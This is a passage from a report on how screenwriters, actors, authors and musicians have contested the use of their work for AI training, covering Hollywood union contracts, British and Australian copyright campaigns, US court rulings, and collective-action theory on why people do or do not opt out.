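The strike lasted 148 days (DLA Piper 2023). The new contract's article on AI goes far beyond an annual meeting (WGA 2023). Studios can still generate scripts with AI, as VICE noted when the strike ended. But a studio that asks a writer to revise an AI-generated screenplay must disclose where it came from and pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, instead of the lower rate for a rewrite. The AI text does not count against the writer's credit. A studio cannot make writers use a program such as ChatGPT,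 and writers need the studio's consent to use one. These rules remove much of what studios would save by using AI.

The guild and the studios did not settle the question of training AI on scripts. Paragraph F records that each side is "reserving all rights". The guild may argue that such training falls within the rights that some television writers keep in their work, and the studios may argue the opposite. A blogger in *Business Musings* (2023) at first thought the guild had "whiffed" on this paragraph and the next one, which provides for meetings about AI twice a year. That seems a little harsh, because without paragraph F the studios could have argued that the writers had given up their claim.

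The strike's effect is easier to judge than that of most protests in this report because the guild recorded the studios' pre-strike offer. In 148 days, the writers won detailed rules on AI-written scripts, where there had been none. On training, they gained one extra meeting a year and the right to keep contesting the practice.

### Actors and their digital doubles

Film and television actors struck for 118 days from July to November 2023, according to their union, SAG-AFTRA. The actors' AI demands centred on digital replicas, which the union's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines as digitally made copies of a performer's voice or likeness.

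Under the 2023 contract, a producer must notify an actor of a scan 48 hours in advance, or when the actor is hired, if that is later. The actor signs a separate consent, and the producer must describe each intended use in reasonably specific terms. Using the digital replica in another film requires new consent. SAG-AFTRA also lists as a gain that producers need an actor's consent to prompt an AI system with the actor's name and features to create a character with, say, that actor's recognisable nose.

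Producers can still refuse to hire someone who will not be scanned. The union told members that producers had always been able to do this but had been less open about it. An actor therefore has much more control over what happens to her replica than over whether it is made, unless she is famous enough to turn the job down.

The contract did not mention training on past performances. The actors' union acknowledged that none of the Hollywood guilds had won a requirement for express consent to it. The union said it had kept the right to challenge such training, as the writers had, and could return to the subject once the courts and the US Copyright Office had taken a position.

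The replica rules restrict one kind of training, because a studio can clone an actor's voice only by giving a model recordings of it. But a general video model trained on 10,000 films can produce people who look like nobody in particular. Every actor in those films contributed to the model, yet the rules protect only those who are recognisable in what it produces.

### Video games and old recordings

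Video game performers, who work under a separate contract, struck from 26 July 2024 until June 2025, longer than the two Hollywood strikes of 2023 combined. The two sides had already settled most other issues, so this strike was much more clearly about AI than the Hollywood strikes were.

In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA and the games employers still disagreed about old recordings. According to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) comparison of the two proposals, the union wanted protection against new AI uses "regardless of when the underlying performances were rendered", while the employers' text covered only work done after the agreement. A games company may hold decades of recordings, and under the employers' version it could have cloned a voice recorded in 2015 without breaching the AI rules.

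In July 2025, SAG-AFTRA members approved a new Interactive Media Agreement with 95% in favour. It requires consent and disclosure for replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without that right, a company could have kept producing dialogue in a striking actor's voice. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit called these rules new standards for AI and digital replicas (Smizer and Thomas (2026), in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*). The AI gains the union announced covered replicas but did not include a general right to refuse training.

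### The 2026 contracts

The next round of Hollywood talks was much calmer. The writers reached a deal after about three weeks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise, and approved it on 24 April. The actors' talks began in February and ended on 2 May (AMPTP, *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review*, 2026). On 4 June, 91.42% of voters approved the actors' contract. Turnout was about 19% (Dalton, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so only about 17% of eligible members voted for it.

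The film and television contracts differ in what they settled.

| Contract | AI output | Digital replicas | Training on past work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers, 2023 | AI text cannot cut a writer's pay or credit | Not covered | Left open, with each side keeping its legal claims |
| Actors, 2023 | Notice and bargaining before a producer uses a wholly synthetic performer | Consent, and usually pay | Not mentioned |
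| Writers, 2026 | 2023 rules kept | Not covered | Notice of some licences, and talks on request |
| Actors, 2026 | Stricter rules on synthetic performers | Wider consent, minimum pay and security | Notice of some licences, and talks on request |

The training clauses are nearly identical. A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial AI system on covered work must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask for a meeting, which may cover "remuneration, if any". Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) reports that the directors' 2026 agreement also requires openness about such licences.

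According to WGA's summary for members, the rule covers scripts and the productions based on them. The contract itself refers only to "literary material" (WGA, 2026), and the summary states that the contract prevails if the two differ. The difference may not matter much, because the actors' clause covers their filmed and recorded performances. A bigger weakness is that the writers' clause requires notice if a studio "grants a license" but sets no deadline, so the guild may hear about a deal only after the studio has signed it.

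The actors gained much more on replicas, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The consent rules now clearly cover replicas made from ordinary film footage without a scan. From July 2027, producers starting a new film will need consent to use a replica for dubbing into another language. During a strike, producers cannot use replicas for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse.

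Producers stated that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that the union and producers had not agreed on a definition of that phrase. The standard still has some force because the union can take violations to arbitration, and damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned.

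Two smaller terms come closer to limiting data collection itself. Producers may use audition recordings only for casting, which should rule out AI training. They also may not use actors' fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except security. In 1983, West Germany's constitutional court similarly required officials to use personal data only for defined purposes. The actors did not get such a limit on their filmed performances, which the studios own and which are worth far more to an AI developer.

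#### Did the earlier strikes help?

The 2023 strikes may have made the studios more willing to compromise in 2026. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios proposed four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones to gain stability, and the actors' union agreed only after the studios had made the extra year worthwhile. The studios evidently had to make concessions in return for labour peace, and not all of these concerned AI. The writers made their health fund a key focus and won a projected $280 million in new company contributions over four years.

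The rules also spread to employers who had not faced a strike in 2023. The advertising contract that the actors' union negotiated in 2025 includes 48 hours' notice and consent rules for replicas. It was the union's first major agreement without a strike since 2022, according to DLA Piper (2025). This suggests that a union can win a rule by striking and then get it from other employers more easily, although advertisers may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits over actors' faces.

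### Do the clauses bind any AI developer?

The training clauses bind the studios that sell the data. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign these contracts, so they have no duties under them. The studios' duty to notify covers a rather narrow set of deals.

| How the developer gets the work | Must the studio notify the union? |
| --- | --- |
| An outside company pays to train a public chatbot or video generator | Yes |
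| A company in the same corporate group trains on it | No |
| An outside company trains on it without paying | No |
| An outside company builds a private model for the studio | Probably not |
| A developer copies it without a licence | No |

The exception for companies in the same group matters most for Amazon and Apple, which both develop AI models. The writers' contract lists Amazon Studios and Apple Development among its companies. If Amazon Studios passed its scripts to Amazon's AI researchers, the clause would not require it to tell the guild.

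In September 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, an AI video company, train a model on its film and television library for the studio's own use. A similar deal today would probably fall under the notice rule's exception for private models, because the model would not be open to the public.

Developers have also obtained Hollywood writing without a licence. In November 2024 *The Atlantic* reported that Apple, Anthropic and Meta, among others, had trained AI on a dataset of subtitles from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. No studio had sold those subtitles for training, so the 2026 clauses would not have required any notice. The writers' guild then urged the studios to take legal action, since the studios generally hold the copyright.

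This gives the studios a reasonable case against a complete ban. A ban in a union contract would stop them from selling licences but would not stop developers from copying without permission. The actors' union similarly warned members in 2023 that a ban on AI could have unintended consequences, because the union could not control companies it did not bargain with. But this argument does not justify the exception for companies in the same group, because the studio's owner controls both companies.

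A union contract can impose conditions on an outside company, as the actors' rules on selling replicas do. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it. The producer can pass on that responsibility only if the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to follow the replica rules, including arbitration. The unions could demand the same for training licences, requiring developers to accept conditions before receiving any films.

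The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that the clause would make licensing writers' work for AI training only "slightly more onerous". That is a fair description. The clause's main value is probably that it lets the guild learn who bought which scripts, and for how much. This would better prepare the guild to demand a share in the next talks. However, the contract runs until May 2030, which is a long time in AI, and the guild may have to sign a confidentiality agreement before it sees the details.

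### Refusing outside the contract

Unions also encourage members to refuse directly. Written By, the magazine of the guild's western branch, advises writers not to consent to AI transcription of pitch meetings on Zoom, because a transcript amounts to free written material. In Britain, members of the actors' union Equity voted in an indicative ballot to refuse digital scanning, according to a Sky News report on the website of the radio station Stage 101. The ballot only tested members' willingness to act, and a lawful strike would need a formal vote. But refusing scans would keep new data from the producer directly, while the Hollywood strikes did so only as a side effect of stopping work.

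The American writers have turned to politicians over scripts that developers already have. Written By reports that the western branch of the Writers Guild of America endorsed a federal bill that would require AI developers to disclose all the copyrighted works in their training data. Such a law could apply to developers that have never hired a screenwriter.

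## What have creators' campaigns won from lawmakers and courts?

Most writers, musicians and illustrators have no union contract with the companies that use their work, so they rely on copyright law. In Britain they stopped a plan to let AI developers train on protected works unless the owner objected, but they did not get the stronger protection they had asked for. In the United States, authors won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic over pirated books. A judge in the same case ruled that a developer may buy a book and train on it without asking the author.

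### Britain's opt-out plan

In December 2024 the British government asked the public how copyright should apply to AI training. British law had an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research, so a company generally needed permission to copy protected works in Britain to train a commercial model. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the consultation's four options and how much support each received.

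| Option | What it would do | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Require a licence in every case | 88% |
| 2 | Allow mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| 3 | Allow mining unless the owner opts out, with rules on transparency | 3% |

The government preferred option 3, which resembles the EU's existing rule. The percentages cover the 10,112 people and organisations who answered the online survey, of whom 1.5% stated no preference. About 1,400 others replied by email, and officials found that their views were much the same. About 80 officials read the responses without using AI.

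People chose whether to respond, and most respondents came from the creative industries, so the 88% is not an estimate of public opinion. More than 3,000 responses used template letters or answers that interested groups had circulated. Even if all 3,000 had come through the online survey and backed licensing, about 83% of the remaining respondents would still have supported it. Most of the technology companies that replied preferred one of the two exceptions, but they were far fewer than the respondents from the creative industries.

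On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its track titles form a sentence telling the government not to legalise "music theft". That day, national and regional newspapers also ran the same front page for the Make It Fair campaign. The album and front page came too late to bring in many consultation responses, but they gave the dispute a much larger audience as it was reaching Parliament.

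### The fight in the House of Lords

The opt-out plan never became a bill. Its opponents instead tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government wanted for other reasons. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, proposed adding duties for AI developers. In January 2025 the Lords approved a version that would have made developers follow British copyright law wherever they trained their models. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove these duties.

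In May, Kidron proposed a narrower amendment requiring developers to disclose which protected works they had used. More than 400 artists and media figures, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, supported her in an open letter. On 12 May the Lords backed the amendment by 272 votes to 125. MPs rejected it, and the bill went back and forth between the two Houses until June, when the Lords gave way.

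The Lords did get something in return, though it placed no new duties on developers. According to *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, the government agreed to publish, by 18 March 2026, an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of protected works in AI development.

On the day of the deadline, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). In her statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), she acknowledged that the vast majority of the creative industries had rejected the opt-out.

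### Did the campaign cause the retreat?

The campaign probably played a large part in the UK government's decision to drop its preference. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three reasons: the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' law. The gaps in the evidence cannot explain the change alone, because the government had no better evidence when it announced its preference in December 2024.

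The plan was also easy for the government to abandon because developers were not very enthusiastic about it. Some respondents from the AI and research sectors thought that an exception with an opt-out would be more restrictive than other countries' rules and would not attract developers to Britain. The government itself was unsure how much investment any reform would bring. Its proposal had angered most creators and had not won over the companies it was meant to attract. A plan with stronger industry support might have survived the same campaign.

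It is harder to say which part of the campaign mattered. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) emphasizes McCartney and John. In an ALCS interview, *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), the chair of the Commons culture committee stressed that the concern she had heard went well beyond famous names. The official documents discuss the consultation at length, so the thousands of ordinary responses are more evident in the government's reasoning than the album is.

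### What British creators did not win

The government dropped its preference and left the law as it was, which only 7% of the survey's respondents had asked for. The decision did not stop data collection, and it gave creators no new choice or binding rule. It did preserve their right to refuse a licence for copying in Britain, which the proposed exception would have reduced to a right to opt out.

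In March 2026 the government promised further work on digital replicas, the labelling of AI-generated material, creators' control over their work, and support for independent creators. Edward Phelan then started a petition for a law that would make developers disclose the protected works they had trained on, much as Kidron had proposed. In August it passed 10,000 signatures, the threshold for a government reply. The reply of 27 August, published in Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, said only that the government was considering what role transparency could play. It also repeated that the government would change copyright law only if it was confident that the change would work for creators, AI companies and the wider economy. That condition makes a new exception less likely, but the government could equally use it to justify delaying a disclosure duty.

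On 13 October, Dinenage wrote to the minister for creative industries (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, because a reorganisation of departments had left this unclear. She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin, and when the review of creators' control would appear. She wrote that the government had still not set out what regulation it intended. By early December 2026, Britain had neither the exception nor a new rule to protect creators.

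### Australia's change of mind

Australian creators seemed to have won a clearer victory. In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she presented this as giving creators certainty. The government would instead look at whether AI companies should pay for works through a collective licensing system.

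The certainty lasted less than a year. In July 2026 AI companies, including Anthropic, were offering billions of dollars of data-centre investment in return for looser rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia AI copyright fight*). They also proposed a fund for creative workers, which met resistance (So, 2026, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded with a speech promising that no company would use Australian books, music, art or news for AI "without the artist's control" (AdNews, 2026, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*).

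Two months later David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled leaked pages of a government consultation paper called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes its two options:

- Once an AI company had signed deals with enough rights companies, it could train on any Australian material that the owner had not protected.
- AI companies would make deals with bodies that represent rightsholders, such as the societies that collect music royalties. These deals would also cover people in the same industry who were not members.

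Under both options, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan a mining exception with an opt-out attached, which is a fair description of the first option. The second is more generous than Britain's plan was, because money would go to bodies that could pass it on to creators. But if a songwriter had never joined a royalty society, her songs would still be included unless she protected them, and someone else would have negotiated the price.

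The plan drew opposition from abroad as well as from Australia. In October a coalition of rightsholders' groups wrote to Albanese that it would amount to a broad mining exception "in all but name" (News/Media Alliance (2026)). In November Australian music, writing and media organisations launched a campaign called "Not theirs to take" (The Point, *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026)). Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, had warned that the country could become a copyright "tax haven". Sims helped to write the 2021 rules that put pressure on Google and Facebook to pay Australian media. He wants AI companies to negotiate licences, with the courts as a fallback (Australasian Lawyer, *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026)).

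The government had not published a draft law when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international alliance of creative industry groups, wrote to Albanese on 2 November. The coalition also reported that the government's own Productivity Commission had recommended waiting three years before creating any exception for AI. Rowland's announcement of October 2025 had no legal force, and ministers could reopen the question if the offers of investment became attractive enough.

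### Is it easier to block a bill than to pass one?

In Britain, blocking a proposal was easier than passing one. Opponents of the opt-out only had to make the government hesitate, while Kidron needed a majority in both chambers and had one only in the Lords. Supporters of a law also have to agree on details, such as how precisely a developer must list its sources, and each detail gives someone a reason to object. The Digital Creators Coalition names Chile, Colombia and Hong Kong as other places that considered weakening copyright for AI training and then decided against it. The coalition is a lobby group that chose its own examples, and it gives no evidence that protest was decisive in any of them.

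Blocking new legislation only helps creators who are content with the existing law. Japan and the European Union adopted their copyright exceptions for data mining in 2018 and 2019, before most creators had heard of generative AI. Creators there would need a new law to gain more protection, so delay now favours developers.

On 29 September 2026, the Dutch journalists' association NVJ, the authors' association Auteursbond and Lira, which collects royalties for writers, protested at Meta's Dutch headquarters in Amsterdam. *Opstand.ai* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that the protest opened a longer campaign named after the Dutch word for "uprising". The organisers demanded transparency, control and fair payment. They wanted a collective agreement because individual writers can rarely bargain with a large technology company.

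The protesters also argued that the EU exception did not cover Meta, because it requires lawful access to a work and they alleged that Meta had taken books from "shadow libraries", large online collections of pirated books. Five weeks later, Advocate General Szpunar gave the EU's Court of Justice an opinion that supports part of their case, since it ruled out obviously illegal sources. The protest had produced no reported concession from Meta, and its organisers expected a court to settle the legal question.

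### What the American lawsuits decided

American copyright law has no specific exception for data mining. Courts apply fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. AI developers rely heavily on fair use, and courts have ruled on that defense three times so far.

| Case | Ruling | What it meant for collecting data |
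| --- | --- | --- |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Developers have a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Training was fair use because the authors had not proved market harm | Meta did not have to change anything, but authors with better evidence could still win |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence, September 2026 | Training was not fair use | Copying a competitor's material to build a rival product is risky |

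In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup separated how the company got the books from what it did with them, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. He compared training a model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write well, and thought authors could object to neither. Two days later, in the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because one person with an AI model can produce countless competing works. He believed training without permission would often be illegal, but Meta won because the thirteen authors had presented no adequate evidence of harm from such competition (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026)).

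The disagreement matters for the many authors whose books a model never reproduces word for word. Their case is weak if only copying counts as harm, but it may be strong if a flood of cheap substitutes also counts and they have the sales figures to prove it.

The ROSS case reached an appeals court, so its ruling carries more weight than the other two. ROSS had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November 2026 overview in The Rio Times, reports that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, therefore reads the ruling too broadly in applying it to AI training wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. ROSS had closed years earlier, so the ruling could not change how the company collected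 data.

The largest disputes are still open. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, filed a brief opposing OpenAI's attempt to win the combined New York cases without a trial. The Alliance argues that licensing markets for training now exist, so a developer that copies without paying takes income from authors. Each licence that a publisher sells strengthens this argument. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic the same month and, according to Mills, also claimed that the company had bypassed technical protections. If courts accept such claims, a website's block could gain legal force in the United States that a robots.txt file lacks on its own.

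### The Anthropic settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies and settled. On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion deal and rejected all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 works at about $3,000 each (Associated Press, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026), and the lawyers received over $101 million (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). Several appeals have followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

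The sum was large enough to discourage piracy. At an assumed $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books covered by the deal for under $10 million, less than 1% of what it agreed to pay. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete or retrain any model. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but the deal covered only books whose copyright had been registered in the United States in time, so many authors got nothing.

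According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic hired a former Google executive in February 2024 to obtain books on a huge scale. It then bought millions of printed copies, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The authors did not sue until that August, so their lawsuit did not cause Anthropic to start buying books. Its staff had already become wary of pirated books for legal reasons, and fear of a lawsuit may have changed the company's practice more than the lawsuit itself did.

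This case does not make it easier for an author to keep her novel out of a training set, and she may earn nothing if a developer buys a second-hand copy. The settlement leaves Alsup's fair use ruling in place, but other courts do not have to follow it (Silicon Canals, 2026).

### Protest or litigation?

Litigation has produced the only large payment so far, and it needs far fewer people than a public campaign. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought a class action that covered hundreds of thousands of books whose owners had never protested. The British campaign mobilised thousands of people, but the law did not change.

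But judges can only apply existing law, and a new exception could have removed the claims on which such lawsuits depend. The British campaign kept it possible for authors to sue over training in Britain. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to the demand for consent, because judges usually award money for past copying, and a company that can afford the damages may treat them as a late licence fee. Creators who want a rule that developers must ask first probably need a legislature to pass it, and their campaigns have achieved least in legislatures.

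### The case for exceptions, and the threat to train elsewhere

Developers want copyright exceptions mainly because advanced models learn from billions of items, and nobody can negotiate separately with the owner of each one. Many companies also told the British government that exceptions would support innovation, while other respondents pointed to benefits for universities and scientists. Supporters can add that copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts in a work.

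Creators use the same argument from scale against opt-outs, and *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (Creators' Rights Alliance, 2026) applies it to LAION's dataset. Collective licensing would help both sides, since a developer could sign with one society instead of a million songwriters. APRA AMCOS, the Australian music royalty society, told AI companies to specify what they needed so that it could negotiate a price.

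Developers can also train their models in another country. A country's copyright law covers copying done there, wherever the author lives. If a company copies a British novel onto a server in Virginia, American law applies. The photo agency Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

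The British government's report predicts that most training will happen in the countries with the most permissive copyright law. It says developers can train on publicly available works without a licence in the United States, the EU and Japan, or can argue that they may. OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly said in September 2026 that the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia while copyright stood in the way. Anthropic has agreed to lease part of a planned data centre in Queensland, but Information Age reports that the company expects to run its models there and not to train them unless the law changes.

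This is good evidence that developers consider copyright when they choose where to train, but weaker evidence that a strict law drives them out. Neither company had been training in Australia, and both stood to gain by making investment sound conditional. Developers also need cheap electricity and large numbers of chips, and the British report says copyright is only one factor.

Because developers can train models abroad, strict copyright law in a country like Britain does little to keep British books out of American models, and looser law might attract little training. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by regulating the sale of a model instead of the copying, as the EU's AI Act does. Kidron's first amendment would have given Britain a similar rule, but the Commons removed it, which may have been the campaign's worst defeat.

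## How many people refuse, and what raises the number?

Most people who object to a data collection supply their data anyway. *Bevölkerungseinstellungen zum Zensus 2011* (Rattinger, 2011) reports that over 40% of West Germans told interviewers they were against the 1987 census a few weeks before it began. Only around 1% were still refusing at the end. Opponents of AI training have mostly won opt-outs, which have an effect only if people use them.

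### Why people who object still comply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which people tend to leave a shared task to others. The conditions are that each person's gain depends mainly on what the others do, taking part burdens each person more than it benefits them, and one person's choice hardly affects anyone else's. Refusing to supply training data usually meets all three. If enough illustrators refuse and a developer agrees to pay, the illustrators who never refused get paid too.

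Suppose that 100,000 illustrators would each gain $500 from a successful refusal, and that each extra refuser raises the chance of success by one in 100,000. An illustrator's own refusal is then worth half a cent to her, which hardly justifies spending ten minutes looking for an opt-out setting. If the others make the same calculation, nobody refuses and everyone misses out on $500. If there were only 200 illustrators, and each refusal raised the chance of success by one in 200, hers would be worth $2.50. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows the project will fail without him, but that a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

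In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups rarely act on a common interest unless something also rewards or penalises each member individually, as strike pay does for union members. Small groups do better, especially if one member has enough at stake to act alone. A national newspaper may have enough at stake to block crawlers on its own, but a freelance columnist does not. In the 1987 census the main individual incentive was the fine, which favoured compliance.

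Olson's theory explains why most people stayed silent better than it explains why others refused. In Freiburg alone, thousands of people held out for weeks after the city demanded money from them, although one missing form made no difference to the count. Principle, anger and the company of friends must also have mattered to them.

### How one person can stop a refusal

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted.

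Two groups of ten illustrators are deciding whether to delete their portfolios from a website. Each illustrator has a threshold, the number of others in the group who must delete theirs first. In the first group the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The second group is the same, except that a slightly more cautious illustrator has replaced the one with a threshold of 1.

| Group | Thresholds | Average threshold | Number who refuse |
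| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Second | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

In the first group, one person deletes her portfolio, the illustrator with a threshold of 1 follows, and each deletion prompts the next until all ten people have deleted theirs. In the second group, one person deletes her portfolio and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for more than one deletion. Yet six of the ten people in this group would truthfully tell a pollster that they would refuse if five colleagues did.

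Real people don't follow their thresholds so strictly, which can help a refusal spread. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. If one of the two illustrators with a threshold of 2 deletes her portfolio on impulse, the other follows and the refusal spreads to the whole group.

The 1983 boycott grew somewhat like the first group. Frohman notes that contemporaries compared it to a snowball, an avalanche and a prairie fire. But nobody measured the protesters' thresholds, and the model is hard to prove wrong afterwards because it can explain both a sudden success and a sudden failure.

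### Who refused the census

Researchers studied opponents of the 1987 census in unusual detail. The federal budget set aside about 3.4 million DM for studies, according to *Volkszählung und die Probleme der Begleitforschung* (vorgänge, 1988), a critique of that research by opponents of the census. *Attitude to the Census* (Gräf, Kühnel and Scheuch, 1987) describes the main project, which combined five separate surveys with a panel that researchers interviewed three times. The second round, in June and July 1987, covered 1,403 people who had agreed to another interview. The panel probably included too few refusers, because people who won't give the state a census form may not welcome an interviewer either.

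Resistance faded as census day approached. In February 1987, 16% of people told the Allensbach polling institute that they planned to boycott the count. In the government's own survey shortly before it began, 2% did. These were different polls, so some of the fall may come from differences in wording. Shortly after the census, over 60% of people approved of it.

The interim results show how opinion differed between the parties' voters.

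| Party the person would vote for | Rather against the census | People interviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greens | 83.6% | 220 |
| Social Democrats | 49.2% | 654 |
| FDP | 31.7% | 120 |
| CDU/CSU | 21.6% | 796 |

The Greens were the only party in this table to campaign for a boycott, but their voters made up only about a quarter of the critics. CDU/CSU voters included almost as many critics as Green voters, about 172 compared with 184, because far more people voted for the CDU/CSU. Critics were younger, better educated and further to the left than supporters of the census. In one survey, over half of the respondents feared that the authorities would pass their data to third parties, and about half saw no need for the census.

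These differences describe who disliked the census, but the interim report found that a critical attitude did not necessarily lead to a boycott, and vorgänge complained that the report did not investigate why. Still, the research offers some clues. Friends and family influenced people's views more than general public opinion did, and most people discussed the census with those who already agreed with them. The Bundesregierung reported that when people refused to accept the forms at all, whole buildings usually refused together. That fits the threshold model, since people in a shared house can see what their neighbours are doing, but it could also mean that like-minded people had chosen to live together.

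The researchers also found that the threat of a fine made people more willing to take part, though only a minority expected the authorities to enforce it. Even among supporters of the census, 55.8% opposed fining boycotters.

The share of people who believed that most of the population supported the census also rose, from 46.6% to 57.5% between surveys. If a person is more willing to refuse when more people seem to be refusing, this shift would have discouraged those who were still undecided.

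### What people say about AI training and what they do

Far more people oppose AI training in opinion surveys than opt out of it. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned by noyb, a privacy group fighting Meta's plans, only 7% wanted the company to train AI on their data. In a British survey of more than 13,000 writers by ALCS, which collects royalties for them, about nine in ten thought developers should ask permission first.

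Companies seldom publish how many users switch training off or send an objection, so the best figures come from elsewhere. In Lawenda's study, at most 2.1% of website owners turned on a ready-made refusal when they had to do so themselves. About 5% of English patients have opted out of having their health records used for research. Neither group matches Meta's users, but both figures suggest that far fewer people would refuse through a settings page than say in surveys that they disapprove.

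The surveys also exaggerate the gap. If 7% want their posts used for training, the other 93% include people who don't care much either way. Others may object strongly without knowing that an opt-out setting exists. The 130,000 people who reshared a message refusing Meta permission were willing to act, but the message had no legal effect.

### What happened when Apple asked

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could track users unless those users had found a setting to limit it. Analytics firms estimate that between about a quarter and nearly a half of users now agree, depending on which apps and users they count, so most people decline on any of these estimates. People's opinions about privacy are unlikely to have changed overnight, so the rise in refusals came mainly from asking everyone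 directly.

The refusals were expensive for Meta and its advertisers. In February 2022 Meta told investors that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta was campaigning against the policy and had a reason to overstate the damage, but experiments support the general point. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, compared Facebook and Instagram advertisements that used data from other apps and websites with ones that did not. Without the data, the typical advertiser's cost of winning a new customer rose by roughly a third.

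Meta responded by rebuilding its advertising systems to depend less on tracking, and its revenue was growing strongly again by 2023. The mass refusal therefore cost the company money for a year or two, until it found substitutes.

Apple could also enforce much of a user's refusal, because the phone then withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise it. A robots.txt rule gives a website owner no such control. Apple also did not depend on the tracking it restricted, whereas a platform that trains AI on its own users' data would lose data by asking their permission. Minton, the Twitch executive, evidently expected a similar result when he said nobody would opt in.

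### Do Not Call and Do Not Track

Two American schemes each gave people a simple way to refuse many companies at once. The Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission opened in June 2003, lets people list their phone numbers to stop sales calls. Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent each website a request not to track the visitor.

| | Do Not Call | Do Not Track |
| --- | --- | --- |
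| What people did | Registered a phone number | Switched on a browser setting |
| How many did it | About 50 million numbers in the first three months | Roughly a quarter of American adults, in surveys from the late 2010s |
| Who had to obey | Most companies that make sales calls, or pay a fine | Nobody |
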